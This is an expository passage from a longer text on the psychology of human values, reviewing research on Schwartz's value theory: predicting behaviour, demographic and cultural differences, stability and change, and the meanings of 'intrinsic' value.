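Hanel and colleagues set out to compare seven models of values as predictors of behaviour, but dropped four, including Rokeach's, because the questionnaires were unreliable or their items overlapped too much. The remaining three were Schwartz's nineteen values, Gouveia's six, and social value orientation, which sorts people by how they divide points between themselves and a stranger. The table shows how much of the variation in students' self-reports each model explained, adjusted for its number of values.

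| Model | Helping others | Mental health | Environmentally friendly behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schwartz's nineteen values | 14% | 16% | 23% |
| Gouveia's six values | 6% | 3% (not statistically significant) | 8% |
| Social value orientation | Under 1% | Under 1% | 2% |

In the main analysis, adding Gouveia's values to Schwartz's did not significantly improve any prediction. Some of the best predictors were values that the original list had not separated. Universalism–nature correlated at 0.48 with environmentally friendly behaviour, compared with 0.22 for each of the other two parts of universalism. Face correlated most strongly with the mental health score.

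Schwartz's list had some advantages in this comparison. The PVQ-RR has 57 items and Gouveia's questionnaire only 18, and correcting for the number of values does not remove the benefit of using more items to measure them. Hanel and colleagues also point out that the PVQ-RR's portraits may resemble the behaviour they are meant to predict. A student who has just said that caring for nature is important to her may remember recycling more often than she did. Nearly all participants in the main analysis were women, and all were psychology students at one university.

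A longer list of values does not always predict outcomes more consistently. In 2013, Georg Datler and colleagues compared Schwartz's ten values with Ronald Inglehart's measure, which places people on a single scale from materialism (physical and economic security) to postmaterialism (freedom and self-expression). According to Hanel and colleagues, Inglehart's measure was less reliable but more consistently predicted outcomes such as openness to immigration, church attendance and life satisfaction.

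## How values guide attitudes and actions

When we compare lists of values by how well they predict behaviour, we assume that values affect what people do. The theory has to explain how values could affect behaviour, and why someone who sincerely values nature may still drive everywhere.

### From a situation to an action

Schwartz describes several processes that connect a value to an action. Something in the situation first has to activate the value. A job offer may activate achievement, and a car accident may activate security. More important values come to mind more easily, so they have more chances to affect behaviour. Some cues fail to activate values, however. *Values psychological perspectives* (2015) suggests that a national flag's effect may depend on whether people see it as an ordinary part of the scene or an obvious attempt to provoke a reaction.

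Important values also direct attention. Schwartz imagines two women looking at the same job. One notices the freedom it offers, while the other notices how it would restrict her social life. Even if both women noticed the freedom and the restriction, they would weigh them differently.

Values then make some options more attractive to a person than others. Psychologists call this attractiveness the option's valence. A challenging job attracts someone who values stimulation but may alarm someone who values security. Schwartz thinks this reaction is often automatic, so an option can feel appealing or threatening before the person compares it with others.

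Most actions serve some values at the expense of others, so a person's choice depends on the priority they give to each. For example, a man who cares about nature may find the bus attractive for that reason, but his car is comfortable and lets him leave when he likes. If pleasure and independence matter more to him, he will drive, even though his concern for nature is sincere.

People are also more likely to plan how to act on a value that matters a great deal to them. Planning makes them more confident and more likely to persist when they meet obstacles.

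### Attitudes as the middle step

In 1988 Pamela Homer and Lynn Kahle proposed that values affect behaviour through attitudes. According to *Social Construction of the Value–Behavior Relation* (Ponizovskiy, Grigoryan and colleagues, 2019), Homer and Kahle found that people's values predicted their attitudes to natural foods, which in turn affected their shopping preferences. On this model, concern for nature, for example, makes people think well of organic vegetables, and this opinion influences what they buy.

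Feather tested a similar idea in 1995 in *Values, Valences, and Choice*. He had 239 university students complete the Schwartz Value Survey and then read ten imaginary situations, each with two possible courses of action that appealed to different values. The students rated how attractive each action was and said which they would choose. Their values predicted both the ratings and the choices. But Ponizovskiy and colleagues report that values no longer predicted the choice once Feather took attractiveness into account. Among students who found an action equally attractive, knowing their values did not help predict who would choose it.

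This is what one would expect if values affect choice by making options more or less attractive. But the test was easy to pass, because asking how attractive an option is comes close to asking whether someone would choose it. The choices were also hypothetical, so nothing could stop people from choosing the action they preferred.

If a value affects a behaviour only through an attitude, the correlation between the value and the behaviour is the product of the value–attitude and attitude–behaviour correlations. For example, fairly strong correlations of 0.4 between the value and the attitude and 0.5 between the attitude and the behaviour produce a weak correlation of 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 between the value and the behaviour.

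Rokeach instead thought people act on their values because they want to be consistent. Ponizovskiy and colleagues also mention a review of brain research that suggests a more direct link, in which values affect how rewarding each option seems. This proposal may not differ much from Feather's, since a more rewarding option is presumably also more attractive.

### Values and attitudes

In 2002–03 the European Social Survey asked more than 35,000 people whether gay men and lesbians "should be free to live their own life as they wish". Schwartz expected conformity and tradition to predict opposition most strongly, because people who hold these values want to follow widely shared expectations and may see any departure from heterosexual family life as a threat. Both values correlated negatively with support for this freedom, while hedonism and universalism correlated positively.

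Schwartz suggests that hedonism leads to acceptance of homosexuality through a concern for personal pleasure, and universalism through tolerance. A shared cause could also explain some of the correlations between values and this attitude. For example, a strict religious upbringing could make someone both value tradition and disapprove of homosexuality.

Diana Boer and Ronald Fischer's 2013 meta-analysis, *How and When Do Personal Values Guide Our Attitudes and Sociality*, combined the results of earlier studies on values and a broad range of social attitudes. According to Victoria University of Wellington's summary, they linked attitudes about care and fairness to the dimension that runs from concern for oneself to concern for others. They also found that the links between values and attitudes depend on where people live.

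Two studies that Ponizovskiy and colleagues review show how large such differences can be. The first found that religious people tended to value conformity and tradition in countries where church and state were on good terms. Where the two were in conflict, religiosity was less closely related to these values and more closely related to universalism. The second found that the relationship between values and left–right politics is reversed in countries with a communist past. A plausible explanation is that the left stands for the old order there, so people who dislike change have a reason to support the left.

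### Behaviour that people report themselves

In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) compared how important people considered each value with how often they performed common behaviours expected to express mainly that value. Stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them. Hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction were moderately related to theirs, while security, conformity, achievement and benevolence were only marginally related.

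Later studies used the same approach for the nineteen values. In Russia, Schwartz and Butenko's *Values and behavior* (2014) found that 18 of them correlated more highly with their own behaviours than with those of any other value. Yang, Zhou and colleagues' *Values and Behavior Among Minorities in Southwest China* (2019) used the same behaviour questionnaire with 532 people, mostly students, from 31 ethnic minorities. Only 13 values correlated most highly with their own behaviours or those of a neighbouring value. This result is clearly weaker than the Russian one, which did not count neighbouring values as successes.

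In 2017, Schwartz and other colleagues extended the approach to four countries to test whether behaviour depends on trade-offs between values. They found that values on one side of the circle promote a behaviour while those on the opposite side inhibit it. Someone who values stimulation may therefore take few risks if they value security just as much. A researcher who measured only stimulation would expect this person to take more risks than they do.

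In all these studies, the researchers chose behaviours because they seemed to express particular values. Some of these behaviours are very close to the values themselves. For example, someone who says they value preserving traditions will probably also say they celebrate religious holidays. High correlations with such behaviours do not show that values matter in the rest of life.

Skimina, Cieciuch and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioral Signatures of Values in Everyday Behavior in Retrospective and Real-Time Self-Reports*, used an existing list of 209 everyday acts that nobody had chosen with values in mind. They asked 703 people in Poland how often they had performed each act in the past year, and measured their values about two weeks later. Most correlations were weak. Tradition correlated most strongly with listening to religious programmes (0.37), and self-direction–thought with buying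 a book (0.32). Universalism–nature correlated with changing a habit to reduce one's environmental impact (0.25). People who valued dominance over others reported doing slightly less housework; the correlation for ironing was −0.17.

Only four of the nineteen values had a clear pattern of related acts: self-direction–thought, stimulation, tradition and universalism–nature. Six more had a weak pattern and nine had none. This is partly because the list contained few acts at work and none that involved cooperation or conflict with other people, so any effects of values such as achievement and benevolence would have been hard to detect.

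Skimina and colleagues also combined the ten acts most closely related to each value into a total. These totals correlated with the values at 0.25 to 0.45, with an average of 0.32. Totals usually give higher correlations than single acts because the effects of chance events, such as illness or a friend's invitation, differ between acts and partly cancel out. For example, if ten acts each correlate at 0.15 with a value and at 0.10 with one another, their total correlates with the value at 10 × 0.15 / √(10 + 90 × 0.10), or about 0.34.

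However, choosing the ten acts out of 209 that correlate most strongly with a value also raises the correlation between their total and that value. If the acts were unrelated to the value and to one another, the ten highest correlations among 703 people would still average about 0.09 by chance, and the total of those ten acts would correlate with the value at about 0.28. The correlation of 0.45 for tradition and self-direction–thought is well above this level, but the 0.25 for face is slightly below it. The chance level would be somewhat lower in practice because many of the acts are correlated with one another.

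Asking people about a whole year relies heavily on memory. In a second study, Skimina and colleagues sent questions to the phones of 374 people seven times a day for a week. Participants wrote down what they had been doing in the past 15 minutes, said whether they had chosen to do it, and rated how important nine values had been to them during the activity. For hedonism, they rated how important it had been to enjoy themselves. The researchers analysed 9,416 voluntary acts to find the kinds of activity in which each value had been unusually important. They found meaningful links between values and ordinary activities. But people rated the values after acting, so some may have worked out what had mattered to them from what they had just done.

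### Behaviour that other people see

People who want to seem consistent may exaggerate how often they act on their values, so reports by others are a useful check. Ponizovskiy and colleagues note that people's values have also matched their behaviour as described by peers. Peers have less reason to make a person's behaviour fit that person's questionnaire answers, but they see only part of what the person does and may assume, for example, that a devout friend prays every day.

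Researchers can avoid both problems by observing behaviour directly. Schwartz did this with a game in which Israeli students divided money between themselves and an unnamed member of their group. To cooperate, a student had to give up the equivalent of 0.20 euros so that the other person received 0.80, the most that person could receive under any option. The table compares the results with those of two studies of political behaviour that relied on what people said they had done. All three studies used centred scores.

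| Value | Cooperating in the game (90 people, Israel) | Voting centre-right, not centre-left (2,849 people, Italy) | Political activism (1,244 people, France) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | −0.37 | 0.14 | −0.14 |
| Achievement | −0.19 | 0.08 | −0.07 |
| Hedonism | −0.18 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| Stimulation | −0.08 | −0.03 | 0.21 |
| Self-direction | 0.06 | −0.08 | 0.17 |
| Universalism | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.28 |
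| Benevolence | 0.38 | −0.18 | 0.10 |
| Tradition | 0.12 | 0.07 | −0.16 |
| Conformity | 0.01 | 0.10 | −0.19 |
| Security | −0.08 | 0.20 | −0.31 |

Schwartz had expected benevolence to favour cooperation most and power to oppose it most, because sharing in this game was more a matter of ordinary decency than of social justice. The correlations with observed behaviour were at least as high as those with reported votes and activism, which suggests that exaggerated reports do not fully explain the link between values and behaviour. However, the game had only 90 players, so its correlations are much less precise.

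Schwartz then divided the players into four groups by whether they scored above or below the median on benevolence and on power. Among those high on benevolence and low on power, 87% cooperated, compared with 35% to 43% in each of the other three groups. He takes this as evidence that people weigh competing values against each other. The result does show that high benevolence alone was not enough for a high rate of cooperation. But if players had weighed one value against the other, those low on benevolence and high on power should have cooperated least, with those high on both or low on both in between. The groups may have been too small to show this difference.

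A smaller study found a similar link. Heilman and Kusev (2020), in *Personal Values Associated with Prosocial Decisions*, asked 63 adults in Romania to choose between ways of dividing hypothetical payments between themselves and another person. Self-transcendence correlated at 0.26 with generosity, and none of the other three higher-order values had a significant correlation. Because the sample was so small, the true correlation could plausibly lie between about 0.02 and 0.48.

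In the Italian study, adults in the Rome region reported how they had voted in 2001. The centre-right emphasised the market, security and the family, while the centre-left emphasised welfare, equality and tolerance. Universalism correlated with voting at −0.28, so it accounted for about 8% of the variation in votes (the square of the correlation). Income, occupation, education, gender, marital status and age each correlated with voting at less than 0.08. Values also explained almost three times as much of the variation as the five personality traits that psychologists most often measure.

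Demographic background matters more in the French data. The correlation between security and political activism weakened from −0.31 to −0.22 after Schwartz controlled for age, gender, education, income and marital status, so part of the original correlation was due to these background differences.

### Does activating a value change what people do?

These correlations cannot show that values cause behaviour. People who often go to church may come to value tradition because of what they hear there. An experiment avoids this problem by activating a value in some people and not in others.

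Bas Verplanken and Rob Holland reported six studies of how values guide choices in *Motivated decision-making* (2002). Part of the research used priming, which brings an idea to mind without asking people to act on it. Schwartz gives the example of coming across words related to a value in a puzzle. After priming, people paid more attention to environmental information, gave it more weight and made more environmentally friendly choices as consumers, but only if environmental values were central to how they saw themselves.

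Other ways of activating values had similar effects. People made choices that fitted their values after acting against those values in an unrelated setting. When Verplanken and Holland made people focus on themselves, those who held altruistic values as central donated in line with those values. Thinking about oneself presumably brings to mind the values that are part of one's identity.

These experiments support the activation step better than a correlation could, because the researchers controlled whether the value came to mind. They did not control how central the value was to each person. Priming may have worked on people who see themselves as environmentalists because they know more about which products are harmful or have more practice in choosing others. The experiments therefore show that bringing a value to mind can change what such people do, but not that caring more about a value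 changes behaviour. To show that, researchers would have to change how much people care, as some of the experiments in the next section do.

### Norms and constraints

In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues report that most studies find weak to moderate links between values and behavior. They propose that the links are stronger among people for whom a value is very important. If so, a single correlation for a whole sample is misleading, because it averages over people who care deeply about a value and people who hardly care about it.

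Circumstances also limit how far people can act on their values. Participants in Skimina and colleagues' phone study said that other people or circumstances had imposed 4,254 of their 13,873 activities, or about 31%. The researchers excluded these activities because they assumed that imposed activities do not reflect a person's values. This is sensible for finding out which activities express a value, but the results therefore describe only activities that were not imposed.

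Bardi and Schwartz suggested that values predict behaviour less well when norms put strong pressure on people to act in a certain way, even if they have a choice. For example, nearly everyone visits a parent in hospital, so the visit reveals little about how much they value benevolence. Hardly anyone faces pressure to go skydiving, so those who go probably want excitement. This would explain why benevolence and conformity were only marginally related to behaviour in their studies, while stimulation was strongly related.

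This explanation has weak support. Yang and colleagues note that many researchers have cited it but few have tested it. Schwartz and Butenko failed to confirm it in Russia, and the four-country study supported it only in Italy. Norms surely affect behaviour, but they may not explain why some values predict it better than others. Another possible explanation is that most people rate benevolence highly. When people differ little in a value, it cannot explain much of the difference in how they act.

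Gender norms might work in the opposite direction. Yang and colleagues cite the idea that people think more carefully before doing something that does not fit their gender role. Careful thought gives values more chance to influence behaviour, so benevolence should predict behaviour better in men, and power better in women.

### Values without reasons

In 1998 the psychologists Gregory Maio and James Olson argued that many values are truisms, meaning beliefs that almost everyone shares and hardly anyone has had to defend or find reasons for. Ponizovskiy and colleagues similarly observe that people accept kindness, health and fairness as good ends without much deliberation.

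Maio and Olson tested whether people know why they hold certain values by asking them to analyse their reasons. Participants often then changed their ratings of the values' importance, which they would have had less cause to do if they had already known their reasons. This effect disappeared when the researchers supplied supporting reasons. The result seems to conflict with Kluckhohn's remark that argument never changes a value immediately, although a changed questionnaire rating may not mean that the value itself has changed.

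People who hold a value without reasons for it can easily fail to act on it when someone gives them reasons to do otherwise. Suppose a manager who sincerely values equality is choosing between a man and a woman for a job, and a colleague argues that hiring the man would avoid costs and staffing problems because he is less likely to take parental leave. If the manager has never thought about why equality matters or what it requires in such a case, she may give way and still rate equality as supremely important the next day.

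### The same value, different actions

The manager might also choose the man without feeling any conflict if it never occurs to her that the decision concerns equality. A value instantiation is a concrete action or situation that a person takes to be an example of an abstract value. Maio argued that some instantiations are more typical than others. Treating people equally regardless of gender is a typical example of equality, while treating them equally regardless of handedness is not, although unfairness to left-handed people would be just as unequal. Experiments that Ponizovskiy and colleagues cite found that thinking about a typical example of a value affected behaviour more than thinking about an unusual one.

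The actions people see as typical of a value vary between countries. In research by Paul Hanel and others, people in Brazil saw saving water as a typical way to protect the environment, but people in Britain did not. The reverse was true of choosing environmentally friendly transport. A study that measured concern for nature only by how much water people saved might therefore find a weaker link between values and actions in Britain, even if people there cared just as much.

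Yang and colleagues cite a finding that people in Turkey consider equality as important as people in other countries do, but attach less importance to gender equality. An average score for equality would not show this difference. Two people may give equality the same rating, yet one may think that a husband who makes all the family's decisions violates it, while the other may think that men and women have different roles and that equality does not apply.

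Such beliefs can change while the value stays the same. Ponizovskiy and colleagues point out that for most of history people considered it natural for men and women to have unequal roles in economic and political life. In the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, scholars and campaigners argued that this violated equality, and the public debate that followed changed what people understood equality to require. Someone who had always cared about equality could therefore begin to support votes for women without caring about equality any more than before.

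Ponizovskiy and colleagues go further than Maio, arguing that a value can motivate an attitude only if the person believes that the attitude expresses the value, and that this belief also determines the direction of the effect. Someone who values nature will favour electric cars if he thinks they are better for the environment than the alternatives, and oppose them if he thinks they are worse. Concern for their own safety may lead most people to accept a polio vaccine, but lead those who believe it is dangerous to refuse it.

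They tested this in an online experiment with 1,724 people. Each participant read about a choice of behaviour, with the behaviour described neutrally, as supporting a value or as working against it. The researchers then asked whether participants believed the behaviour expressed the value, how they felt about it and whether they intended to do it. In all three rounds of the experiment, participants' beliefs about whether the behaviour expressed the value strongly affected the link between their values and their attitudes and intentions, and determined whether that link was positive or negative.

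A value can look irrelevant to an action when it matters a great deal, if people disagree about whether the action serves that value. Suppose concern for nature correlates at 0.3 with buying an electric car among people who think such cars help the environment, and at −0.3 among people who think they harm it. If the two groups are the same size and otherwise similar, the correlation in the whole sample will be about zero. Skimina and colleagues describe a related problem, in which opposite values lead different people to the same act. One person may volunteer out of kindness and another to impress an employer, so neither value correlates with volunteering.

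The experiment measured intentions about imaginary choices, so it cannot show how much these beliefs affect what people do. Researchers could also use the idea to excuse any failed prediction by supposing afterwards that people didn't see the action as an example of the value. To avoid this, they need to ask people in advance which actions they think express a value, as well as how important the value is to them.

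## How value priorities form, differ and change

A woman who values freedom may look for a job that offers it, and having that job may lead her to value freedom more. Because people's values and circumstances shape each other, differences in values between groups are often hard to explain.

### Adapting to circumstances

Schwartz argues that people usually give more importance to values they can easily attain and less to those they cannot. For example, people whose jobs let them make their own decisions come to value self-direction more. Parents of young children have to avoid risky activities, so they have a reason to care less about stimulation.

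Power and security are exceptions, because people value them more when they cannot attain them. People who suffer economic hardship and social upheaval value both more than people who live in comfort and safety. Schwartz explains this with the psychologist Abraham Maslow's distinction between deficit needs and growth needs. Deficit needs, such as safety, weaken once a person has met them, but growth needs do not, so someone who has started to make his own decisions may want to make more of them.

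This explanation fits wealth better than dominance, though power includes both. Poor people have good reason to care more about money, but no obvious reason to want to give orders. The list of nineteen values separates wealth from dominance, so researchers could test whether hardship affects only how much people value wealth.

Comparing people in different jobs cannot show that they adapted their values to their work, because people who already valued self-direction may have chosen jobs with more freedom. Schwartz acknowledges the same problem for education. Schooling may encourage self-direction, but people who value self-direction and achievement also tend to stay in education longer.

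### Genes and family

Children as young as five can recognise and distinguish values, according to research reviewed in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022). At that age the family is the most important social influence on values. But if a mother and daughter both value tradition, the mother may have taught her daughter to value it, passed on genes that make it appealing, or both.

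Twin studies try to separate these influences. Identical twins share practically all their genes, while fraternal twins share about half of those that vary between people, but both kinds usually grow up in the same home. A simple estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that is due to genetic differences, is:

heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins)

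Suppose identical twins' scores for tradition correlate at 0.40 and fraternal twins' at 0.25. Heritability is then 0.30, and the family environment that twins share accounts for another 0.10. The remaining 0.60 comes from experiences they do not share and from measurement error, so an unreliable questionnaire makes both genes and family look less important than they are. The estimate assumes that identical twins' environments are no more alike than fraternal twins'.

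Zacharopoulos, Lancaster and colleagues (2016), in *The genetics of neuroticism and human values*, report that in twin studies some of the same genetic differences contribute to both values and personality. They also studied a score that combines many genetic differences linked to neuroticism, the tendency to feel negative emotions. The score's correlations with the values rose and fell in a wave around the circle of values, as Schwartz's theory predicts. Genes could produce this pattern indirectly, for example by making a child anxious, which might lead the child to value security.

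### Age, gender and education

Schwartz correlated values with age, gender and years of education among about 35,000 people in 20 countries. A positive number in the gender column means that women gave the value higher priority than men did.

| Value | Age | Being female | Education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.20 |
| Conformity | 0.32 | 0.02 | −0.22 |
| Tradition | 0.33 | 0.08 | −0.22 |
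| Benevolence | 0.13 | 0.18 | −0.04 |
| Universalism | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.06 |
| Self-direction | −0.08 | −0.06 | 0.19 |
| Stimulation | −0.37 | −0.09 | 0.16 |
| Hedonism | −0.33 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
| Achievement | −0.26 | −0.12 | 0.14 |
| Power | −0.09 | −0.14 | 0.02 |

Age correlates more strongly with value priorities than education or gender does, but even its largest correlation, with stimulation, accounts for only about 14% of the differences between people. The largest correlation for education accounts for about 5%, and the largest for gender about 3%. Some of the link with education may be due to age, because older Europeans generally spent fewer years at school.

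The gender differences are small. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* (Smallenbroek and Stanciu, 2024) reports that women in a Dutch survey scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than men on benevolence. If the scores follow a normal distribution, a randomly chosen woman would give benevolence higher priority than a randomly chosen man about 59% of the time. Schwartz reports that the general pattern holds on average across 70 countries, but that the size of the differences varies considerably and that men and women do not differ consistently on conformity or tradition.

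Universalism rises with education only from the last years of secondary school, and it is substantially higher among people who attend university. University may broaden students' concern for others, or people who already have that concern may be more likely to attend.

Grouping values into broad categories can hide some of the differences between age groups. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) predicted people's ages better from 20 separate value items than from the ten values or four higher-order values. Their data came from 80,814 people who took an online quiz that matched them with *Star Wars* characters. Most participants were young and all had chosen to take the quiz, so the exact age pattern may not hold for the general population.

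### A ranking that most societies share

The average ranking of the values is similar in most countries. In *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, Schwartz and Bardi (2001) compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations, then checked the result with teachers from 56 nations and students from 54. The table gives average SVS ratings, adjusted so that each sample has the same overall average, and includes the teachers from Singapore for comparison.

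| Value | 13 nations | Teachers, 56 nations | Teachers, Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.67 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 3.97 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 4.71 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 4.56 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 3.60 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 2.91 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 3.58 |
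| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.47 |

Schwartz and Bardi correlated each nation's ratings of the ten values with the average ratings of the other nations. The median correlation was 0.92 for the 13 nations, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. These correlations overstate the agreement because they depend heavily on the three lowest-rated values, power, tradition and stimulation, which account for about 62% of the variation among the ten averages in the first column. A country that also rates these three low can have a high correlation even if it orders the others differently. For example, Singapore's teachers put security first and self-direction fifth, yet their correlation was 0.89.

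The shared ranking is also a useful baseline for comparing groups. Teachers in Singapore rank benevolence second, but they rate it almost the same as teachers elsewhere do. They rank tradition only seventh, yet they rate it 0.56 points higher than teachers elsewhere do, the largest difference for any value.

Black African samples were the main exception. They rated conformity highest and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Some of these samples gave unreliable answers, but this cannot fully explain the difference, because the African nations' rankings correlated with one another at more than 0.9, which random answers would not produce.

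Schwartz and Bardi suggest that societies encourage the values they need most. On this account, benevolence ranks first because families and other close groups cannot survive without cooperation. Universalism ranks a little lower because it concerns outsiders, and during a conflict it may weaken loyalty to the group. The explanation is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the ranking, and they present it as tentative.

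### Variation within and between countries

People within a country can differ in their values even when national averages are similar. Researchers estimate how much of the variation lies between countries by comparing the spread of the national averages with the spread of individuals around their own country's average. In the 13 nations, the standard deviation of the national averages ranged from 0.18 for universalism to 0.55 for tradition. If individuals within each country had a standard deviation of 1 point, differences between countries would account for about 3% of the total variation in universalism and 23% in tradition. If it were 0.8 points, the figure for tradition would be about 32%. On either assumption, most of the variation lies within countries. Translations that lack scalar invariance could also create some of the differences between countries.

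A country's culture is not the same as the average of its people's values. Two countries may have the same average score for tradition even if nearly everyone in one rates it as moderately important, while people in the other either cherish it or reject it. Public life in the two countries would probably be very different.

Which values go together may also depend on whether individuals or societies are compared. For example, a society with strict ranks might teach leaders to command and followers to accept their place. Authority and humility might then both receive higher average ratings there than elsewhere, even though few individuals in that society value both. Schwartz and Bardi therefore recommend comparing cultures on dimensions derived from differences between countries. Ralston, Egri and colleagues (2011) reported scores at both levels for business managers and professionals in 50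 societies, using the ten basic values for individuals and dimensions such as hierarchy, egalitarianism and mastery for societies.

### Ageing or generation?

The correlations between age and values could arise because people change as they grow older or because each generation grew up in different conditions. For example, older people may value stimulation less because their strength is declining or because they grew up in poorer and more dangerous times. Both explanations predict much the same pattern, so a survey from a single year cannot separate them.

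Following one generation for many years shows whether its members change, but not whether ageing or events caused the change. Following several generations is better, because researchers can compare people who reach the same age in different years. Even this does not fully solve the problem, because a person's age is the survey year minus their birth year. Suppose the importance of hedonism falls by 0.02 points for each year people age. The data would look the same if ageing had no effect, each later birth year raised hedonism by 0.02 points, and each passing calendar year lowered it by 0.02 points for everyone. To choose between these explanations, researchers must assume something about at least one of the three effects.

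Two teams reached different conclusions from the same Dutch survey. Leijen and colleagues followed 1,599 people from 2008 to 2020. In 2008, Millennials (born 1980–1992) gave hedonism much higher priority than people born before 1946, and neither group's priority changed significantly over the twelve years. Leijen and colleagues therefore attributed the difference to generation and concluded that generation explains most of the value differences between adults of different ages.

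Smallenbroek and Stanciu studied 10,860 people aged 25 to 70, divided them into narrower birth groups and accounted for economic growth and unemployment. They attributed most of the differences to age but also found a generational difference in hedonism. Leijen and colleagues included only people who had answered in all seven waves, about a quarter of the original participants, so their sample may be less representative. But Smallenbroek and Stanciu's conclusion depends on the assumption that economic conditions capture most of what changed in Dutch society over the period. They also measured hedonism with a single item, "a comfortable life", which is not quite the pursuit of pleasure that Schwartz meant.

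Both teams found that values changed most among younger adults. In Leijen and colleagues' study, for example, the importance Millennials gave to stimulation fell by about half a point on a seven-point scale.

### How stable are a person's values?

Stability in value priorities can mean that people keep their positions relative to one another, or that the average importance of a value stays the same. If everyone came to value security more by the same small amount, the average would rise but people's relative positions would not change.

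A 2009 study by Bardi and colleagues included adults in Australia who reported their values twice, two years apart. *Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the correlations between the two occasions ranged from 0.26 for power to 0.58 for self-direction. Measurement error reduces these correlations, which seem low for something that is supposed to characterise a person.

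The Dutch data allow a rough estimate of how much apparent value change is measurement error. The average correlation between people's scores was 0.53 over one year and 0.44 over twelve. If few people's values changed in the first year, most of the gap between 0.53 and 1 is due to error. Dividing 0.44 by 0.53 then gives a corrected twelve-year correlation of about 0.83, which suggests that people's relative positions are quite stable. Smallenbroek and Stanciu report that about half of the variation in their data is within individuals and describe it as value change, but much of it may also be error.

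Average priorities change gradually. Leijen and colleagues report that Vecchione and colleagues followed 107 young adults for eight years from the age of 21 or 22. Self-transcendence, conservation and power became more important, while achievement became less important. Smallenbroek and colleagues studied 242 highly educated German peace activists and sympathisers from an average age of 28 to 46. On a scale from 0 to 8, conservation rose from 4.67 to 5.16. Openness to change fell at first but had returned to its starting level by the end. In a representative German sample followed for up to 26 years, openness to change declined overall, so its recovery among the activists may be specific to people like them.

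### Can experiments change values?

Researchers have also tried to change people's values in experiments. Russo, Danioni and colleagues (2022), in *Changing Personal Values through Value-Manipulation Tasks*, reviewed 25 of these experiments, most of them with university students. The effects were usually small to medium.

One of these experiments tested whether strengthening a value weakens its opposite. In 2009, Maio and colleagues had 175 students in Britain rank their values. The researchers then showed most of them an invented ranking, supposedly by their peers, with one of the four higher-order values at the top. These students read a short essay about that value and wrote about why their peers might think it important. The value became more important to them, and its opposite less important. This is better evidence of conflict within a person than a correlation across people would be.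 However, a ranking that puts one value first has to put others lower, so the students may simply have copied what they thought their peers preferred.

A later German experiment avoided this problem. Döring and Hillbrink showed some of their 154 adolescent participants scenes from *Into the Wild*, a film about a young man who gives up ordinary life for the wilderness, while the others did a puzzle. Those who saw the scenes came to value stimulation, self-direction and universalism more, and conservation less. This replicates the main result with a different method, at least for openness to change and conservation.

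Arieli and colleagues tested whether a change in values also changes behaviour. In a 30-minute session, Israeli students read evidence that people are kinder than most of us think, recalled a time they had helped someone, and wrote an essay to persuade others that benevolence matters. Self-transcendence rose by 0.53 standard deviations, and in a second experiment students became more willing to help. But the students had also learned that helping is common, so they may have been following a norm rather than acting on a stronger value.

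Only two of the 25 experiments tested whether the change lasted. In another of Arieli and colleagues' experiments, with 58 students, the effect was still 0.43 standard deviations after four weeks. Hirose asked people in Japan to imagine how they would feel if they attained each value. After three months, only protection of the environment, social justice and social order were still more important to them than before. Russo and colleagues suggest that political debate in Japan at the time may have helped sustain two of these. The other experiments may have done little more than briefly bring a value to mind. Journals are less likely to publish failed attempts, so the average effect is probably smaller than the review suggests.

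Russo and colleagues think lasting change requires new circumstances or repeated experience. They cite a study of four people who lived in a sealed space simulator for 180 days. Benevolence rose and universalism fell, each by about two standard deviations. This is very weak evidence because the study had only four participants and no control group, but their view fits Schwartz's account of adaptation.

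## Whether the values are intrinsic, and whether being valued makes a thing valuable

Surveys and experiments can show what people value, how strongly they value it and what makes them value it more or less, but not, by themselves, whether any of it is worth valuing. Calling the ten basic values "intrinsic" doesn't settle that question, because the word has several meanings and only one of them implies that a thing is good whatever people think of it.

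### Three meanings of "intrinsic"

People want some things for their own sake and others only as a means. The woman with the job offer may want an evening with her father because she likes being with him, but she wants the train ticket only because it gets her there. Philosophers say that something has final value if it is valuable for its own sake.

"Intrinsic" can also mean good in itself, regardless of who wants it. According to *A Distinction in Value* (1999), philosophers who follow G. E. Moore count a thing as intrinsically valuable insofar as its value depends on its internal properties. Moore's test was to imagine the thing existing alone and ask whether it would still be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* notes that some people find this kind of value in wildernesses untouched by humans or in certain animal species.

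Moral philosophers traditionally saw no difference between the value a thing has for its own sake (final value) and the value it has because of its internal properties (intrinsic value). In *Two distinctions in goodness*, Korsgaard (1983) argued that they are separate. A widow may treasure her husband's ring for its own sake and refuse a perfect copy. The ring has final value for her, but that value comes from its history, not its internal properties. Korsgaard warns that people who confuse the two kinds of value will treat a song, or anything else that is good because it is pleasant, as a mere means to pleasure.

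Psychologists who study motivation use "intrinsic" in yet another sense. *Further examining the American dream* (Kasser and Ryan, 1996) defines intrinsic goals as those that fit people's inherent tendency to grow, and extrinsic goals as those that focus on rewards or praise. Self-acceptance, affiliation and community feeling are intrinsic, while financial success, an attractive appearance and social recognition are extrinsic. This classification depends on what the goal is, not on why a particular person wants it, so a miser who loves money for its own sake still has an extrinsic goal. A salesman who makes friends only to find customers could still count as pursuing affiliation, which is an intrinsic goal.

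Schwartz's values fit these meanings to different degrees:

| Meaning of "intrinsic" | Test | Do the ten basic values qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Wanted for its own sake | Would the person still want it if it led to nothing else? | Often, but the definition does not require it |
| Good in itself | Would it be good even if nobody wanted it? | The theory makes no such claim |
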